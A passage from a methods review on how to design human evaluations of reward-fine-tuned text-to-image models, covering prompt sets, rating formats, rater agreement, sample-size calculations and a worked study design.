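Experts don't always object to reward-tuned images. In *DanceGRPO*, human artists preferred the fine-tuned FLUX.1 to the base model on a set of 240 prompts. In contrast, Shen and colleagues' annotators gave a DanceGRPO version of FLUX.1 fewer top grades for realism than they gave the base model. The two groups saw images from different training runs. Shen and colleagues' version was trained on HPSv2.1 alone, whereas *DanceGRPO* also describes a version with a second reward that made the images look more natural. The artists also gave only an overall preference, while the annotators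 graded realism. So the conflict may have little to do with who the raters were.

No published study appears to have asked experts and ordinary users the same question about the same images from a reward-tuned model. The closest is *DesignBridge* (2026), a study of fashion images with three professional designers and nine target users. Both groups rated images from a base model and two fine-tuned versions of it, and preferred those from the fine-tuned versions. But the designers rated accuracy and consistency while the users rated satisfaction, and the fine-tuning does not seem to have used a reward score.

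*Organic or Diffused* (2024) had crowd workers, professional artists and expert artists judge whether a person or an AI had made each image they saw from a shared pool of 670. It would not be hard to run the missing study the same way, using pairs of images from a base model and its fine-tuned version.

If experts prefer the base model and users prefer the fine-tuned one, the users may have missed defects that the experts saw, or noticed them and not cared. To find out which, researchers could have experts circle the defects in both models' images for half of the pairs, then show these pairs to a new group of users. If the fine-tuned model's win rate falls on the circled pairs, many of the first group probably overlooked the defects and might have been disappointed later when they printed the picture. If the win rate stays the same, the defects probably matter mainly to professionals. Because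 the circles could themselves make users more critical, some pairs should have circles around harmless details.

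## Prompt sets, question formats and sample sizes

Raters can find damage from fine-tuning only if the prompts reveal it. A model that can no longer draw a plain pencil sketch will pass a test that contains only cinematic portraits, whether crowd workers or art directors judge it. The wording of the rating form and the number of images also limit what a study can find.

### The usual prompt sets

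Most of the human studies covered here took their prompts from a few sources:

| Prompt set | Size | Origin | Emphasis | Reward models with data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 200 | Google researchers, to test a new model | Long text, rare words, misspellings | None of the common ones |
| PartiPrompts | 1,632 | Google researchers, to test a new model | Many subjects and kinds of difficulty | None of the common ones |
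| HPDv2 benchmark | 3,200 | DiffusionDB and photo captions | Four styles, including photographs | HPSv2 |
| DiffusionDB | About 1.8 million | Users of Stable Diffusion | Art, with many style words | ImageReward, HPSv2 |
| Arena prompts | 1,000 in the test by Ban and colleagues | Visitors to Arena | Whatever visitors want to see | Ban and colleagues' own reward |

Annotators also agree less on harder prompts. When Otani and colleagues had crowd workers grade four older models, alpha for faithfulness was 0.48 on photo captions, 0.40 on PartiPrompts and only 0.19 on DrawBench. For realism it was 0.41, 0.21 and 0.13. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports a similar drop in kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, from 0.57 and 0.58 on two sets of captions to 0.33 on a set of prompts. A study using DrawBench therefore needs more prompts than one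 using captions, but DrawBench has only 200.

Arena prompts can be much longer. The difficult ones selected in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) average about 430 words, and each breaks down into about 30 yes/no questions. These prompts are good for checking whether training has made a model leave out details. Raters can't keep 430 words in mind while comparing two images, so they need the list of questions.

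### Testing on familiar prompts

Many teams test a model on the kind of prompt used to develop its reward model. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues took most of their test prompts from DiffusionDB, as ImageReward's developers had. Shen and colleagues tested models trained on HPSv2.1 with prompts from the HPDv2 benchmark, and Ban and colleagues used Arena for both training and testing.

This doesn't always hide damage, since Shen and colleagues' annotators still noticed a loss of realism. But a familiar test set contains few of the requests that were rare in training, so those requests barely affect the overall win rate. If 3% of the test prompts ask for plain line drawings, and the win rate on those falls from 50% to 20%, the overall win rate falls by 0.9 points, which no ordinary study would detect.

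A test set may leave out some kinds of prompts. Ban and colleagues removed prompts from their Arena set that were very short, not in English or dependent on obscure names. They also had a language model expand every test prompt before giving it to the image model. Their model could have become worse at unexpanded three-word prompts or French ones without affecting the test results, though visitors to the public leaderboard might have noticed.

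When the model judge compared images for the 791 outside prompts, the main Stage 1 model kept a smaller lead, but two experimental versions no longer beat the base model:

| Version of FLUX.2-dev | Win rate over base, Arena prompts | Win rate over base, outside prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Main Stage 1 model | 64.2% | 56.3% |
| Penalized for additions on every prompt | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| Rewarded for passing the defect checks | 52.6% | 46.7% |
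| Preference reward only | 50.7% | 52.7% |

The version penalized for additions on every prompt looked like a clear improvement on Arena prompts, but was no better than the base model on other prompts. Choosing the best checkpoint explains little of that drop. The version rewarded for passing the defect checks was slightly ahead of the base model on Arena prompts, but fell behind it on the others by just more than the margin of error. A team that tested only on Arena prompts would have missed both problems.

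### Strict, neutral and open prompts

The penalty for adding details that the prompt didn't mention depends on what the user wanted. Ban and colleagues had a language model label their 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom each one allows. It labelled 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and failed to label the other 12. A request for a spaceship with no background is strict, so a glowing nebula behind the ship is a fault. Their example of a country road in an Impressionist style allows additions such as a woman or some flowers by the roadside.

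Penalizing additions only on prompts labeled strict raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena-trained reward and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. The version penalized on every prompt sometimes removed harmless scenery and left a flat white background.

A human study that mixes the three kinds of prompt can miss a large change. Imagine a fine-tuned model that adds a flourish to every picture:

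| Invented example | Share of prompts | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 35% |
| Neutral | 45% | 50% |
| Open | 24% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Training made the model much better for people who want to be surprised but much worse for those who need exactly what they asked for. These changes cancel out, so the overall result makes it look as if training had no effect. If the team had used only short, evocative prompts, it would have reported a win rate of 70%.

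Sorting prompts this way is easier with two groups than with three. When Ban and colleagues checked the labels by hand, more than half of the disagreements were over whether a prompt was neutral or open. A small study could therefore use only clearly strict and clearly open prompts.

### Gecko: the same models under four formats

The best evidence on how prompts and question formats affect results comes from a Google study, *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 100,000 annotations on about 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from ten existing datasets, resampled to cover more skills. A language model wrote the other half to test 12 skills and 36 narrower ones, and people checked these prompts. For example, "1 cat" tests a simpler kind of counting than "1 cat and 3 dogs".

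Four models made images for these prompts, and raters judged faithfulness in four formats: a single grade for each image, a word-by-word check against the prompt, yes/no questions about the image's content, and a side-by-side comparison of two images. The table shows the average ratings from the first three formats, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Resampled: grade | Resampled: words | Resampled: yes/no | Skills: grade | Skills: words | Skills: yes/no |
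|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

SDXL had the highest average on the resampled prompts in all three formats, and Muse had the highest on the skills prompts. This change in the top model is uncertain, because SDXL and Muse were about level on the resampled prompts when Wiles and colleagues applied a strict significance threshold (p < 0.001).

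The change in last place is harder to dismiss. On the resampled prompts, Imagen came last when raters gave a single grade or judged word by word, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last when they answered yes/no questions. The gap between the two models is at least about seven standard errors for both single grades and yes/no answers, but the two formats favor different models. Raters agreed unusually little when grading Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these prompts (alpha 0.36), so its grades are less reliable. Even so, a team comparing only these two models could have ranked either one higher, depending on the question format it used.

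A base model and its fine-tuned version are usually more alike than Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are, so the question format could easily determine whether a study reports a gain or a loss in faithfulness. Teams should choose the prompts and question format before they see any ratings.

Wiles and colleagues also identified prompts on which raters agreed, 531 of the resampled ones and 725 of the others. Results from the different question formats conflicted less on these prompts. But using only these prompts excludes ones such as "a futuristic sculpture", which people find hard to judge. Those prompts don't specify a style, so a drift towards gloss or photorealism may be easiest to see in the images they produce.

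### Pairs or grades

Side-by-side comparison had the lowest agreement in the Gecko study. Alpha was below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 comparisons (six pairs of models on two sets of prompts). For word-by-word judgements, alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.82.

Alpha for single-image grades and alpha for comparisons measure different things, so a higher alpha for single images doesn't by itself show that judging images one at a time is better. When raters grade single images, much of their agreement comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. For example, raters all give high grades to images of a red ball and low grades to images of seven differently coloured umbrellas. In a comparison, both images come from the same prompt, so this source of agreement disappears.

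Suppose that differences between prompts contribute 0.6 to the variance of the grades, differences between images for the same prompt 0.2, and rater noise 0.4. Two raters' grades then have a correlation of

(0.6 + 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67

If each rater instead subtracts one image's grade from the other's, the prompt's difficulty cancels out and the correlation is

(2 × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.33

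The raters and images are the same in both cases. A study of fine-tuning measures the difference between two models, and it may fail to detect that difference even when agreement on single grades is high.

Otani and colleagues considered both comparisons and grades, and chose grades. They accept that comparisons are easier for raters and tend to give more consistent answers. But an image can win a comparison because the other image is bad, and the models used for comparison go out of date quickly, so results from different years have no common scale.

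Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, chose pairwise comparisons over grades for video. They argue that grades need detailed instructions and are still noisy. Comparisons become expensive with many models because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so the team skipped pairs it judged less informative, which cut the cost by about half.

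The case for pairwise comparison is stronger than usual in reward fine-tuning, because there are often only two models and the base model is always a relevant baseline for measuring what training changed. Grades or yes/no questions are still needed to detect defects that both models share and to track a series of models over several years. The formats can also disagree on individual prompts. In the Gecko study, judgements of single images predicted the winner of a side-by-side comparison only about 70% of the time, even on the prompts where raters agreed most.

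### The wording of questions and labels

Small changes to a rating form can matter as much as the choice between asking people to compare pairs of images and asking them to grade each image. Otani and colleagues tested two versions of a five-point form, using the same set-up as their screening experiment.

In the first version, raters graded image quality from "very poor" to "very good". In the second, they judged whether the image looked like an AI-generated photo or a real one, and nearly every grade had a description, such as "Probably a real photo, but with irregular textures and shapes". Alpha rose from 0.18 with the first version to 0.39 with the second.

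For faithfulness, both versions asked how well the image matched the description, and only the labels changed. For example, "Matches somehow" became "Has several minor discrepancies". Alpha rose from 0.07 with the vague labels to 0.26 with the specific ones. If we treat alpha as the correlation between raters, the formula for the reliability of averaged grades implies that it would take about 14 raters with the vague labels to match three with the specific ones. For realism, it would take about nine.

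The realism result calls for some caution because raters answered a different question on the second form. A rater could call a waxy but beautiful portrait "very good" and also recognize it as AI-generated, so the second question is better for finding overoptimization. But it had a right answer because half the images were photographs. Raters may agree less when every image comes from a generator, and the question doesn't apply to images in other styles, such as watercolours.

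### How many prompts and how many raters

Otani and colleagues give two different figures for the number of prompts needed. In their review of earlier papers, they cite their own experiment as showing that a stable ranking of competing models takes more than 500 samples. But in their account of that experiment, they write that more than 100 prompts are enough for their four models.

They don't explain the difference, but it probably depends on which models have to be told apart. The effect size d is the difference between two models' average grades divided by the standard deviation of the grades. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

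prompts = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The two closest models on faithfulness, LAFITE and CogView2, had average grades of 3.73 and 3.55. The effect size between them was 0.18, which takes about 480 prompts to detect. The next-smallest effect size, for realism, was 0.39, which takes about 100. By these estimates, 100 prompts are enough to determine which model ranks higher in every comparison except LAFITE versus CogView2 on faithfulness, for which 500 are enough.

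By the same formula, a study using DrawBench's 200 prompts can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or more. Otani and colleagues found no significant difference in realism between Stable Diffusion and GLIDE on DrawBench (effect size 0.21, p = 0.10), but they did find one on 1,337 PartiPrompts (0.33). The effect of mild damage from fine-tuning may well be smaller than both of these.

They also suggest treating a gain of more than 0.5 on the five-point scale as safe to report when a study has few ratings. That threshold is sensible for a team claiming an improvement, but a team checking for damage should not use it, because they would dismiss a real drop of 0.4.

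Three raters per image is a common choice. *ImagenHub* (2023) settled on three after ten people rated 15 images and the average barely changed with the number of raters. Otani and colleagues found less stable results when they collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images. With only a few of those ratings, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes scored higher than real photographs on faithfulness. However, they had chosen these images because raters disagreed on them, so typical images should need fewer ratings.

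In *EvalMuse-40K*, three people grade each image, and three more grade it if the first grades differ by two points or more. Limiting the extra grading to disputed images leaves most of the budget for more prompts.

### What papers leave out

Older papers report few of these choices. In Otani and colleagues' survey, which covers 2017 to 2022, 20 papers included human evaluations. Of these, 18 reported the number of images or prompts, 11 the number of raters, five the instructions and only four the number of ratings per sample.

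No later survey of text-to-image papers seems to exist, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation. Of these, 44 relied on automatic scores alone, and only two used agreement between raters to check quality. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that papers on long-form text generation still omit important details of their human studies. Conference checklists could help more, but authors fill them in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

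Otani and colleagues published a template that covers the numbers of prompts, ratings and raters, and the instructions, pay, entry requirements and agreement. *SCOOTER* (2025) criticises their protocol for having no attention checks and too little guidance on statistics. The template wasn't designed for fine-tuned models, so it leaves out which reward the team used and how they chose the checkpoint.

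### A worked design

Suppose a team has fine-tuned an open generator on PickScore, using prompts from its own users. It has already chosen a checkpoint with a separate set of prompts, and wants to know whether the images have become worse in any way that matters. It could test 800 new prompts in four groups:

| Group | Prompts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the team's own users | 200 | The effect on the kind of request used in training |
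| Strict prompts from other sources | 200 | Unrequested additions and missing details |
| Open prompts from other sources | 200 | A house style, or images that have become dull |
| Difficult prompts from other sources | 200 | Errors in counts, lettering, hands and named art styles |

PartiPrompts could supply some of the outside prompts, and people who don't know what the reward favours could write the rest. If the product normally expands users' prompts, the team should also test some prompts without expansion.

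Different raters fill in each of three forms:

| What the rater sees | Questions | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One image, from either model | What, if anything, looks wrong? Is each requested item there? How serious are the visible flaws? | 3 per image, and 3 more if the flaw grades differ by two or more |
| One image from each model, same seed | Which fits the prompt better? Which looks more artificial? Which would you rather have? | 3 per pair |
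| Six images from each model, for 100 of the prompts | Which set is more varied? Which set do you prefer? | 3 per pair of sets |

The open question comes first so that the checklist doesn't influence the answer. The flaw grades range from "no visible flaws" to "flaws that make the image unusable", labels that work for a watercolour as well as a photograph. On strict prompts, raters also use the first form to report whether the image contains anything prominent that the prompt did not request. The same screened raters judge both models' images, with some obviously flawed images mixed in as an attention check.

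The first form needs 4,800 responses, the second 2,400 and the third 300. If each response takes 30 seconds on the first two forms and a minute on the third, the work takes 65 hours. At the $10 an hour that Otani and colleagues' crowd workers earned, it costs $650, plus platform fees and any extra votes.

With a correlation of 0.3 between votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 2.5 points for all 800 prompts and 5 points for a group of 200. A 44% win rate on strict prompts would therefore be a warning, but 47% could be due to chance. To find out whether training went on too long, the team should also show raters an earlier checkpoint beside the chosen one.

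The second form alone gives 12 results (three questions for each of four groups). If training had changed nothing and the results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The team should therefore name its main results in advance, for example the flaw grades and the faithfulness votes over all prompts. It can treat a surprising result in one group as a lead to test on new prompts.

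Besides the details in Otani and colleagues' template, the team should report:

- the training reward, and where the prompts behind it came from
- how it chose the checkpoint, and on which prompts
- the generation settings, including any expansion of the prompts
- wins, losses and ties for each group and question
- the full distribution of grades for both models, not only the averages
- any prompts or raters it removed, and why

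The four groups are equal in size, but users' requests probably aren't evenly split between them. To calculate an overall win rate, the team should weight each group by its share of real use and publish the weights. If it also releases the images and individual votes, as Otani and colleagues did with their ratings, a reader who mostly needs strict illustrations can reweight the results.
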